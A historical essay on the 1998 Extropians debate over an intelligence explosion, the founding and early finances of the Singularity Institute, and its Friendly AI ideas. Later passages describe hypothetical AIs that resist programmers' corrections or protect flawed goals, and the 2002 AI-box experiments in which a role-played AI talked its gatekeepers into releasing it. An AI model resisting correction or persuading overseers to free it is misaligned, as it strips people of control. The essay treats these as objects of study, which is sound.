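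Hanson found only one argument for the speed of this transformation. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection. Humans adapt much faster because they can try things out in their heads, and computers will be able to run such trials faster still. Hanson restated this as a general rule, that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and made two objections to it:

- Economic growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the only processor available, the human brain, ran no faster.
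- Computer processors had become vastly faster over the last century, but growth had hardly sped up.

Finney replied that many things affect growth, so the first objection didn't show that powerful computers would make no difference. He answered the second objection by saying that there might be a threshold, and that computers might still be too weak for their contribution to show. He suggested comparing the world's total brainpower with its total computing power, and expected computing power to be greater within a few decades.

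Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that all human brains together supply 100 units of thinking, and all computers supply 1 unit, which doubles every two years. After ten years the total has risen only from 101 to 132, and an economist would see little effect. After twenty years it is 1,124, and from then on it almost doubles every two years.

Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, growth would settle at a doubling every two years or so, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. Finney had also imagined laboratories producing new ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson thought economic growth had long worked this way, since there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

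With Finney's threshold, Vinge's claim survives the second objection, but no one could test the claim until computers were near the threshold, so data from 1998 could not be evidence for or against it.

On 18 September Hanson made a similar objection to the accelerating series in "Staring into the Singularity". He asked what was supposed to determine the time needed to double computer speed. It couldn't be total human thought, he argued, because the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. It probably wasn't the thought put into chip research either, because nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if companies hired twice as many chip engineers the next year.

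Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers. In 2020, four economists published figures that support him. By then, keeping chips on their usual doubling schedule took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Damien Sullivan objected instead that the feedback had already begun. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and they probably couldn't have designed current chips without the earlier ones. This loop had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

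### A few large insights or many small ones

The longest dispute was between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few big successes among many failures, and he expected a seed AI to advance in the same way.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be almost as good an AI programmer as the experts. He thought this was very far from true, so expertise in AI must consist largely of small insights that take years to collect.

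Yudkowsky wrote the page within eight hours. It had five entries of about a sentence each. The entry for neural networks described capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. The other four summarised a speech-recognition program, a theory of vision, a program that made analogies, and Eurisko. He conceded that reading the page wouldn't make anyone an expert, but denied that this helped Hanson's case, since the main idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences and takes years to understand.

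This is a fair reply to Hanson's test, since a large insight can be short to state and slow to learn. But it also supports part of Hanson's case. It takes years to learn the physics that the two sentences presuppose, and Yudkowsky himself described science as a structure built mostly from small insights. A machine that had to acquire that structure for itself would need more than the page contains.

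Hanson also pointed out that Eurisko's author, Lenat, had drawn the opposite lesson from it. Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, which was the purpose of his CYC project. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He wrote that Lenat had succeeded with one large insight and then failed with many small ones when CYC missed its major goals.

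Yudkowsky was right that CYC would not lead to general AI. To his credit, his page also included neural networks, the method that did best. But researchers had known the idea behind them for decades by 1998, and it was evidently not enough on its own. Neural networks outperformed other methods only after many smaller improvements in training and much more data and computing power.

Yudkowsky also cited new work by Allen Orr, a biologist at the University of Rochester, on the sizes of the mutations by which a species adapts. Orr's model gave an exponential distribution, with a few large mutations and many more small ones. Yudkowsky took this as support, but it fits both positions. In an exponential distribution, the largest tenth of the steps contribute about a third of the total change. If insights in AI follow the same pattern, each large one contributes far more than the average, but the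 smaller ones together still account for most of the progress.

The dispute mattered because the two sides drew different conclusions about how fast AI could advance. If most progress comes from a few insights, a program that finds the right one could leap far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a given model of AI either to reach its full potential within a few hours or to slow so much that it would need centuries. If progress comes from many small insights, a program has to accumulate them, and its rivals have time to keep up.

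A subscriber named John Clark noticed a gap in the second inference. He asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 insights remain and human researchers find 500 a year. They would need twenty years, while a machine working a thousand times faster would need about a week. Hanson's view about the size of insights therefore implies slow progress only if no machine becomes that fast while most of the insights are still missing. Hanson answered that he would first have to hear why the rate should rise so much, and that he would rather return to Vinge.

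### Was there anything to compare a seed AI with?

Hanson wanted to judge the speed of self-improvement by what had happened before. Yudkowsky cited the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as an example of a sudden leap. Hanson replied that the sudden changes in history had been in the rate of growth, never in the level, and that the number of Cro-Magnons hadn't risen a hundredfold in a few years. Even an economy that suddenly went from doubling every thousand years to doubling every fifteen would need a century to grow a hundredfold. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up again, but thought this gave very little support to stories of "AI gods in a few weeks".

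Yudkowsky gave the same answer as he had given More, that no past case contained the loop in which a mind redesigns itself. He expressed the difference as an equation:

y′ = P(y)

Here y is the AI's intelligence, y′ is the rate at which y increases, and P is the progress that a mind of that intelligence can make. In human history, by contrast, the rate depended on something outside the mind, such as evolution.

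The equation describes the loop correctly but doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows, because that depends on P. If P(y) is 0.05y, with time in years, intelligence grows by about 5 per cent a year. If P(y) is 0.05y² and y starts at 1, intelligence becomes infinite after twenty years. If P(y) is constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. Yudkowsky didn't propose a form for P, and he said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He only wanted to show why the analogies failed.

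Yudkowsky based his own forecast on what he called simulating a highly abstract system, and he set it out in steps. After the steps that took the AI to human intelligence, he wrote "Begin guesses". The first guess was a sudden leap to abilities very far above human ones, which was the claim Hanson most wanted him to defend.

On 17 September Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. He named about ten processes that Yudkowsky might accept as comparisons, including the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and the progress of AI research. If Yudkowsky rejected them all, Hanson asked him to state his theory concisely and to say whether anyone else used it and what evidence could support it. The next day, in a reply about Moore's law, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed the singularity would happen because he personally thought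 he could bring it about, a reason that critics had no way to check.

Yudkowsky and Hanson made more progress in private. On 1 October, eleven days after the official two weeks had ended, Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, forwarded to the mailing list a message he had mistakenly sent only to Hanson. It quoted Hanson's best argument, which was that a programmer with a list of ideas for improving the AI naturally tries the most promising first, so later improvements should be smaller and harder. Yudkowsky agreed that any one list would probably behave like this, but replied that the AI could write a new list each time it became more intelligent, and that if it couldn't, it had reached a bottleneck. The disagreement had narrowed to whether the new list would be good enough to make up for the ideas already used.

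### How it ended

Hanson spent much of the fortnight trying to bring the discussion back to Vinge. On 11 September Yudkowsky objected that Vinge's idea was too abstract to test, and that a debate needed a specific model, such as his own, with assumptions people could challenge. Hanson answered that he had wanted Vinge to fill in the details. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, Hanson would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

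Yudkowsky replied within the hour that this was the wrong subject. He said Hanson was discussing an idea in Vinge's mind, while his own question was about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that might happen to a civilisation. He thought Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it. People could look up facts about the Earth without relying on Vinge, who was the only source of facts about himself.

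This is sound as a general principle, because a claim can be true even if the person who made it never defends it properly. But it also removed the fixed claim that Hanson had organised the debate around. If everyone may defend their own version, a critic who refutes one leaves the others unanswered.

On 16 September Vinge restated his milder position and added that it left the form of the world after the singularity entirely open. For fun, he ranked the possibilities, with a very abrupt takeoff as the most likely. Next was no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large systems.

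Hanson gave up half an hour later. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, and admitted that his attempt to focus the discussion had been a mistake. Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhuman minds. He had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but they weren't part of his concept, and he wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each participant sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. It ends with the line "And they are still debating." Hanson and Yudkowsky were still debating the same question on a blog ten years later, where Hanson opened by asking when companies that make tools for improving other tools could set off unusually fast growth. The exchange later became a book, with corrections and extra citations.

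### Did the criticism make anyone more accurate?

In 1998, Vinge weakened his claim about unknowable minds, and Yudkowsky stopped treating the accelerating series as a literal forecast. Neither changed his main conclusion. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan was just as urgent, so two weeks of objections from an economist had no visible effect on his dates.

Dated predictions give a better test, though people often avoided making them. In September 1998 a newspaper reporter wrote that futurists rarely worried about exactly how or when their predictions would come true. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson 1998) quotes the complaint that More sent to the list. More had told the reporter only that he wouldn't date a major breakthrough in life extension, because it depended on other breakthroughs that nobody could time. His caution was reasonable, but nobody can show that an undated prediction is wrong.

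In 1995, seven Extropians, including Eric Drexler and Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be machines that eat asteroids and reproduce. Tabarrok (2023) revisited these estimates in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*. Neither development had arrived by 2026, so any date that has already passed was wrong, and it is too early to judge later ones.

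Neither of the Extropians' two forecasts came true, but they were about the hardest a forecaster could choose. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two professional futurists, listed 100 technical advances they thought likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about 45 per cent came true, although the panel that graded them disagreed a good deal about how many. New uses for lasers were among the best forecasts, while human hibernation, which the Extropians' forecasts more closely resemble, was among the worst. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* finds a similar pattern among futurists in general, who tend to be right about what is technically feasible and too optimistic about when it will come.

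Tabarrok was more impressed by the list's range, and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk its members had already covered in 1996. When a critic suggested that the Extropians had accomplished little directly, More defended them on similar grounds, naming people and projects that had come out of the movement. Both accounts are good evidence that the list produced ideas early, but they don't show that it was good at separating true ideas from false ones.

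Members of the circle knew about this problem, and Hanson had proposed betting on disputed scientific questions as a remedy. The odds would show what informed people believed, and those who were wrong would lose money. From 1994 a website called Idea Futures let anyone try this with play money. But a bet needs a question that somebody can eventually settle, and most of the arguments of September 1998 never produced one.

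### Would referees have done better?

*Extropy Online* published the comments, Vinge's replies and a selection from the discussion on 4 November 1998, eleven weeks after Hanson had announced the debate. Refereeing would certainly have been slower, since a leading economics journal then commonly took about two years to accept a paper. Many journals would also have rejected papers on the subject without sending them to referees.

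Unlike Hanson, an editor could have required Vinge to defend his timing or remove it, and Yudkowsky to support his claim of a sudden leap with something other than his own confidence. On the list, both men could leave these questions open without losing readers.

Referees miss many flaws. In an experiment published in 1998, editors of the *British Medical Journal* put eight deliberate weaknesses into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers. Those who replied noticed two on average. Hanson, Finney, Sullivan and Clark each found a real gap in an argument within days. They objected publicly and under their own names, so anyone could judge the objection as well as the claim.

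Academic publishing keeps a much better record than a mailing list does. The debate first appeared in an academic book fifteen years later, when *The Transhumanist Reader* printed 24 pages of it in 2013 under the names of Hanson and seven other commenters, but not Yudkowsky. His exchange with Hanson can be read only on the web, where volunteers keep the list's archive. The archive was hard to navigate until another volunteer built a searchable copy, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which later grew to about 256,000 messages.

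## How did the Singularity Institute come to be founded in 2000, and what did it do first?

The volunteers on the Extropians list could debate superintelligence and archive their arguments, but they had no way to pay anyone to build it. In November 1996 a subscriber suggested raising money at Star Trek conventions. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Plan in Advance*, called the idea impractical and inadequate, though "at least" something. He thought a serious project should raise venture capital if it could soon make a profit, and otherwise get its money from one person who had grown rich on earlier ventures. He wrote that anything else was "just *asking* to become a cult".

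He wanted complete plans for every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, ready for when a rich person took an interest. He also wanted someone to list the researchers whose work mattered, with their salaries, and the investors who might help, with notes on how generous and how controlling they were. He asked which credentials impressed investors most, in case he needed a figurehead. But he told readers not to volunteer to him, because he didn't think he could write a long step-by-step plan, though he offered to look for logical flaws in someone else's.

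By March 1999, Yudkowsky was also asking for a job. In *NOW* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he proposed a foundation to turn his design for a seed AI, "Coding a Transhuman AI", into a working program. With a few million dollars, it could hire him and perhaps a few others to finish the design. It would also employ someone to raise more money from rich men in Silicon Valley, and run a website to recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He invited wealthy subscribers to say anonymously what they might fund, so that nobody would pester them.

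Two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. He hoped that poor enthusiasts and internet millionaires would meet there and learn from each other. He vetted every applicant, but a millionaire could join if he merely thought he might be interested, because the movement was "oversupplied with brains relative to money". Subscribers had to take discussions of ethics, or of whether a future was desirable in principle, back to the Extropians.

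The list opened on 11 April. The charter gives the date as Sunday, 11 March, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the March date, but of the two dates only 11 April was a Sunday.

### "The Plan to Singularity"

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky made "The Plan to Singularity" public. The 403-kilobyte document was the plan he had asked others to write in 1996. It set out fourteen technical stages, from a new programming language to "Transcendence", and proposed a nonprofit institute to pay for the work that volunteers could not do.

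Yudkowsky divided the institute's growth into four stages based on how much money it could raise. He warned that the figures might be off by an order of magnitude, because he had found hardly any financial histories of nonprofits on the web.

| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to obtain nonprofit status, with a board but no staff |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, working on the language and on the AI |
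| Mid-term | About $10 million | Teams of developers, professional writers, a paid recruiter and an office |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI itself, research in cognitive science and large-scale publicity |

He didn't say whether these were yearly sums, but he checked the second against the Foresight Institute's spending of $404,000 in 1997, which suggests that they were. So does his startup estimate. He wanted about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 available in all, so that the project could survive for three years. With $100,000 a year to cover two programmers and everything else, neither could have earned much more than $50,000. He thought the founders could launch the project with only $30,000 and hope that more money followed.

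Yudkowsky insisted on paying people. He disliked the idea that anyone who really wanted to save the world should do it for nothing after work. He also argued that a plan that needs half of people's greatest possible effort can survive a setback, while one that needs 90 per cent leaves nothing in reserve and burns out its programmers. He admitted that holding out for adequate funding might be the riskier choice if the funding never came.

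By now Yudkowsky had turned against venture capital, his first preference in 1996. He thought a company would take too long to build and would probably fail. An investor would also want to keep the design secret, and he thought one paid developer and a thousand volunteers working on open code would achieve more than ten paid developers. He also wrote that the project's aim was to end the human condition and that any profit would be a side effect.

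Charitable foundations usually pay for particular projects within their own remit, so the institute might have to do whatever it could get a grant for. As a last resort, Yudkowsky considered building an AI that taught children mathematics, which many foundations would support, though it would divert researchers from the real goal. Wealthy individuals could give money without such conditions, so his main strategy was to find at least one donor rich enough that the institute could stop worrying about funds. A single backer had been part of every version of the plan since 1996.

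He also worried about what the backers might do once they had power. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run and the board of directors loses its nerve, or starts demanding changes to the design. He wanted the engineers who best understood the AI to make such decisions. To protect them, the institute would publish its code and its accounts, including salaries, and let staff leave together and start again elsewhere. These measures would restrain a meddling board but would not protect against the engineers' own mistakes.

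He did not want to be the founder. He wrote that founding an organisation took a well-known set of personality traits that he lacked, and he advertised for someone with charisma, drive and a talent for organising.

### Why 2010, and preferably 2005

Yudkowsky based both dates on a race between AI and nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which he expected governments to turn into weapons. To compare the two, he estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough interfered. He called this "CRNS time", for Current Rate No Singularity.

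His estimate for AI was 2020. For nanotechnology he started from 2015, the date a magazine had attributed to Eric Drexler, and revised his estimate to even odds by 2012. He did not expect uploading until 2040, so he dismissed it as a way of winning the race. He thought programmers could speed up AI more easily because they needed little equipment, but they would have to bring it forward by about a decade.

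Finishing an AI in 2005 was better than finishing one in 2010 because, by Yudkowsky's estimates, nanotechnology was less likely to have arrived first. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. If the remaining chances split evenly between early and late dates, it had a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving before 2002 and a 17.5 per cent chance before 2007. Interpolation gives an AI finished in 2005 about a one in nine chance of coming too late, and one finished in 2010 more than a one in three chance. Yudkowsky then moved the date for even odds forward to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and new investment, so by his own figures an AI finished on the official target date would have had only about a half chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

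Even as deadlines, the dates were based on guesses about two technologies that nobody had built. He also admitted that he had trouble picturing how a nanotechnological war would start or what stages the technology would go through first.

### July 2000

Brian Atkins, the institute's backer, came from the Extropians mailing list rather than the list Yudkowsky had set up to attract millionaires. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog post that reproduces the Wikipedia article on the institute, Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who, like Yudkowsky, had subscribed to the Extropians list for several years. Atkins, Yudkowsky and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the Atlanta area in July 2000, and the Atkinses provided its first funding.

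Sources give different days for the institute's founding. The copied Wikipedia article gives 22 July. The institute's own "About" page, quoted in Timelines, gives 27 July as the day the three founders incorporated it under Georgia's nonprofit law. The second date has better support because it comes from the institute and refers to a definite legal act. The founders may have agreed to go ahead, or signed the papers, on 22 July, but that is a guess.

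On its first Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It kept this wording until 2006.

On 1 September, five weeks after the incorporation, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team could design a seed AI in three stages, without a supporting industry or open code. He attributed the change to understanding the problem better since the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", and kept the old strategy as a fallback. The change also weakened his protection against a meddling board, since staff can easily leave and take a program with them only if its code is public.

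The institute could not offer donors a tax deduction until the following spring. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001), signing as its research fellow, told the Extropians on 8 April that it had become a public charity and was now accepting donations by cheque or PayPal. He added in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on Foresight's website, that the institute was analysing seed AI and friendly goals and had begun to promote them to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still to bring about the singularity directly.

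### The accounts to 2004

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a Form 990 for every year since 2000. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI*, analysed the forms for 2002 to 2009 but had no data for 2000 or 2001. He had no connection with the institute and had never donated to it, but his findings persuaded him to do so.

| Year | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Founders' money | The three founders |
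| 2001 | Tax-deductible donations from April | Yudkowsky as research fellow; Dmitriy Myshkin leading the Flare project |
| 2002 | A surplus; a research grant to Yudkowsky | Christian Rovner joined as volunteer coordinator in September |
| 2003 | A surplus; a research grant to Yudkowsky | The institute was looking for an executive director |
| 2004 | A surplus; a research grant to Yudkowsky; $35,000 from one appeal; about $32,450 left at the end of the year | Tyler Emerson, executive director; Michael Anissimov, part-time advocacy director; Michael Wilson, associate researcher |

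The institute's three surpluses together came to no more than $32,450, unless it was in debt at the start of 2002. The appeal from July to October 2004 raised more than the institute had left at Christmas. Yudkowsky had wanted $300,000 available for the first three years, but after more than four years the institute held about a tenth of that.

Funding may well have doubled every year up to 2002, as stated in the copied article, but if it started small enough, two doublings would have required only a few new donors.

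Yudkowsky now had the paid position working on AI that he had asked for in 1999. Until 2005 the institute paid him through research grants instead of a salary. Reinhart reports that, according to a statement in the returns, no public funds went into these grants because Yudkowsky was also an officer of the institute. The money therefore probably came from someone close to the institute, most likely the Atkinses, although the statement doesn't name them.

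He had much more trouble finding an executive director. In April 2003 he was still telling readers of SL4, a mailing list he had started in 2000, that the institute needed one. Emerson took the post in March 2004, three and a half years after the founding. The copied article counts Emerson as only the second full-time employee, but Rovner's post was also full-time, so Rovner was presumably unpaid.

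The donors were mostly transhumanists and futurists who already believed in the cause. In 1996 Yudkowsky had warned that money from enthusiasts would encourage a cult to form. The Atkinses were closer to the single rich backer he had preferred, but they too were believers from the same mailing list.

### A language for an AI to read

The institute's first software project was Flare, the programming language at the start of the Plan's fourteen stages. The institute formally launched development on 23 July 2001, under Myshkin. Flare was to be open source, although the institute no longer intended to build the AI as open source.

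Flare's designers called it an "annotative" language. A Flare program would be stored in XML, a format that uses tags to label each piece of a text, and anyone could add another tag to any piece without disturbing programs that didn't use that tag. For instance, a debugger could tag a number with a record of the calculation that had produced it, and other programs would ignore the tag and go on using the number.

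This would be convenient for human programmers, but Yudkowsky's larger purpose was to help an AI rewrite itself. Such an AI has to work out what each part of its code is for, and it could read this from the labels. In the Plan, later versions of the language would lead to a compiler that improved itself, and eventually to the seed AI. Flare was also meant to attract programmers who had no interest in the singularity but wanted a better language.

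Timelines dates the official cancellation of Flare to 2003, but the copied Wikipedia article says the institute quietly shelved it within a year of the launch. Both can be right if work stopped in 2002 and the announcement came later. According to the article, the institute concluded that inventing a language for AI showed ignorance of the theoretical problem. Programmers can label a piece of code with its purpose only if they know that purpose, and nobody knew which pieces a mind would need.

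Yudkowsky tried to answer that question in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". He released a draft in April 2002, for a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. He argued that earlier researchers had failed because each had tried to explain intelligence by a single mechanism, such as logic or neural networks. He described a mind as five layers, each built out of the one below:

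- Code, which in a human corresponds to the neurons and their wiring.
- Sensory modalities, such as vision, which find edges, shapes and other regularities in the incoming data.
- Concepts, which the mind abstracts from experience and can use again.
- Thoughts, which combine concepts for a single occasion.
- Deliberation, which is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans something.

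People can easily imagine a triangular light bulb even if they have never seen one. On this theory, the concept "triangular" changes the shape of a remembered bulb in the mind's visual system, and the resulting thought can lead to another, such as how to screw the bulb in. A program that only stores the words "triangular" and "light bulb" cannot do this.

The paper gives a clearer account of how the parts might cooperate than anything Yudkowsky had written in the 1990s. But he had not built any of the layers, and the paper does not explain how the code is supposed to produce concepts, which is the hardest part. The book finally appeared in 2007.

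### How a Friendly AI was supposed to keep its goals

"Creating Friendly AI" was the institute's most important early publication. Yudkowsky released version 0.9 ten days after the tax announcement and version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, together with safety guidelines modelled on Foresight's guidelines for nanotechnology. The institute published the book-length work without outside referees.

He began by asking people to stop imagining an AI as a human being in a box. Evolution gave people ambition, resentment and a habit of putting themselves first because these traits helped their ancestors have children. An AI has no such ancestors and will have these drives only if someone builds them in. On this view, an AI that obeys reluctantly while waiting for a chance to rebel is a product of our imagination. The danger is that the programmers give it the wrong goals by mistake, and most of the design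 is about noticing and correcting mistakes.

In the first part of the design, the AI values friendliness for its own sake and everything else only as a means to it. For example, it might study chemistry to design a medicine that people need. If the medicine turns out to be poisonous, the AI no longer wants to make it and has no reason to study that chemistry. Even its own survival matters only because a working AI can do more good than a broken one. This structure also protects the goal of friendliness, because a friendly AI can foresee that a less friendly version of itself would do less good, so it won't choose to become one.

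But an AI that protects its goal is disastrous if the programmers wrote that goal down wrongly. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat their description of friendliness as possibly mistaken evidence about what friendliness is. Suppose they tell it to keep patients free from pain, and it works out that it could do this by leaving everybody permanently unconscious. If the programmers protested, an AI that took the instruction as its final goal would regard their protests as an obstacle, while Yudkowsky's AI would take them as new information about what the instruction was for.

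Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine how its programmers had arrived at their opinions rather than simply copy them, because the programmers may be prejudiced or selfish. A programmer who looks down on foreigners may also care about fairness and be ashamed of the prejudice once he notices it. The AI should then give weight to his concern for fairness and discount the prejudice, as he would himself if he could think more clearly.

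Finally, there could be an error in the part of the program that does all this. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI regard its own goal system as the result of a possibly flawed attempt to build something friendly. If it found that a typing error had changed one of its goals, it would want to repair the goal, because its makers had not intended the change. He also proposed precautions for the early stages, such as having the AI be honest with its programmers and pause for them to check it if it began to improve unexpectedly fast.

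Treating instructions as evidence was the best idea in the book. In 2016 Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley described a similar idea mathematically, with a robot that is unsure what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. Such a robot can have a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person may know something it doesn't.

Somebody still has to write a program that can tell what its makers were trying to do. If that program interprets "trying" slightly wrong, the AI will judge every later correction by the wrong standard, including corrections to the standard itself. A robot that has become certain of what people want also no longer has a reason to listen to them. Yudkowsky explained what the AI should conclude in such cases, but he did not give equations or code that would make it reach those conclusions.

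### From hurrying to caution

When Yudkowsky wrote the Plan, he was still in a hurry and thought humanity could not risk being "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity it got. He still trusted a superintelligence to behave well, so a badly designed AI seemed to him much less dangerous than a delay.

Yet the institute had the word "Friendly" in its official purpose from its first tax return. Yudkowsky explained why in autobiographical essays in 2008. He wrote that he began studying how to give an AI morals in 2000 as a kind of insurance, in case he was wrong to think that intelligence led to goodness. As he worked on this more carefully, it seemed more likely that he would need the insurance. For some time he conceded points without saying that his old view had been mistaken, which he later described as fighting a rearguard action against the truth.

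Timelines places the whole change between 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky called its decisive moment his "naturalistic awakening". He had pictured a superintelligence as an extremely wise person, but he came to see it as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goal specifies. For example, better hardware helps a chess program find better moves, but no amount of hardware will make it consider whether to let a child win. Bostrom had made the same point in 1998 with his park bench example.

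In 2002 Yudkowsky also tested a common reply to such worries, that people could keep a dangerous AI locked up and only talk to it. He played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, by typed messages, to let him out. Nathan Russell took part in March, and David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list, in July. Both had been confident that they would refuse, and both let him out. This shows that such confidence is unreliable, but how hard the task was remains unclear, because there were only two trials, both with people from Yudkowsky's circle, and he kept the conversations secret.

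The new view undermined the argument for speed, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that waiting leaves a 40 per cent chance that nanotechnology kills everyone, and that rushing to build an AI cuts this to 10 per cent. Rushing is better if the AI is sure to be benevolent. But if half of hastily built AIs would also kill everyone, the chance of disaster from rushing is 10 per cent plus half of the remaining 90, or 55 per cent. Waiting is then better, at least until someone knows how to build a safe AI. In the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky recognised that he could have destroyed the world if his early project had worked.

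Documents from the time fit this account quite well, although Yudkowsky wrote those essays at least five years after the event, and people often tidy up the story of how they changed their minds. "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) already treats a mistake in the goals as the main danger, a year and a half after the Plan had told readers not to be picky. On his website, he later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which puts the break at about the end of that year. He also argued there that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. The first such mind might therefore decide the future, and its makers would have to get the goals right beforehand.

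The change led Yudkowsky to publish an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, in 2003. He also planned a book on rationality, which he hoped would attract the exceptionally good programmers he needed. In May 2004 he also proposed a new goal for the AI in "Collective Volition". The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on the wishes they would then share. It would follow everyone's intentions instead of its programmers', but these would be even harder to interpret.

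The institute still intended to build an AI. In June 2004 it published "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer", which described the people it wanted for its development team. By then it had dropped Flare and expected to write the AI in C++ or Java.

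## Did having an institute keep the work going?

At the end of 2004, the Singularity Institute had about $32,000 and a handful of staff, and it had already abandoned its first software project. The institute still exists under its newer name. The Extropy Institute, which was older and had been well known in the 1990s, closed in 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, had about forty staff at its height and closed in 2024.

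Whether an arrangement kept the work going depends on what counts as keeping it going. Four things are possible to check:

- Paid time, meaning that somebody drew a salary or grant for the work year after year.
- Recruitment of new people, including some who could take over from the founders.
- Preservation of documents, so that an outsider can still read what people wrote.
- A stable research aim.

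No arrangement did well on all four.

| Arrangement | Paid time | New people | Documents | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now MIRI | Continuous, though thin until the 2010s | Yes, including its later leaders | Early work public; most new research private from 2018 | Moved from building an AI to stopping others from building one |
| Extropy Institute | Ended some time before October 2000 | Members and volunteers | Website kept as a library; magazine survives in scans | Stable but very broad |
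| University posts | Secure for Hanson; for Bostrom's institute, until 2024 | Many at Oxford, until a freeze in 2020 | Journals, books and a university archive | Stable but broad; AI became central at Oxford only around 2011 |
| No institution | None for this subject | None | Personal web pages | Up to each writer |

### From one researcher to a staff

In its early years the Singularity Institute depended almost entirely on Yudkowsky. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists six of the institute's foundational publications, and Yudkowsky wrote all three from 2008 or earlier. The first by anyone else is a 2009 mathematical paper by Peter de Blanc. If Yudkowsky had left in 2005, hardly anybody could have continued his research.

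Tyler Emerson, executive director from March 2004 until early 2009, took over the organising and fundraising that Yudkowsky had said he was unsuited to. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of its prospective donors lived. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000. According to Timelines, other donors had given the full amount by 19 February 2006, so the appeal brought in $200,000, about six times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors, and he and later his foundation remained important donors until 2015.

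The institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in May 2006. By 2011 the summit drew about a thousand people and was beginning to make a profit. But the institute still kept running low on cash when it had to pay staff or rent a hall, so its 2011 plan proposed arranging lines of credit. The institute would hire two more full-time researchers only if yearly donations rose by $500,000.

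Much larger sums came later. Grants through Open Philanthropy totalled about $14 million between 2016 and 2020, and an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million in 2021. By then the institute had been through a theft and an unfavourable outside review, but it had kept paying researchers throughout.

The Singularity Institute's best source of recruits was LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009 with essays he had already written for a blog. Many of its visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. The institute called the site's community a critical source of money and talent.

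Some recruits went on to lead the institute. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended one of the institute's mathematics workshops in December 2013. He joined the staff the next year and succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015. Neither man had taken part in the debates of the 1990s, so the leadership had passed to people new to the subject.

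### A purpose that moved away from building

The institute changed the purpose stated on its Form 990 three times, as Timelines records.

| Years | Stated purpose, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 to 2009 | Develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and foster a research community |
| 2010 to 2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technologies |
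| 2013 to 2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity and advice, and build one only "as necessary" |

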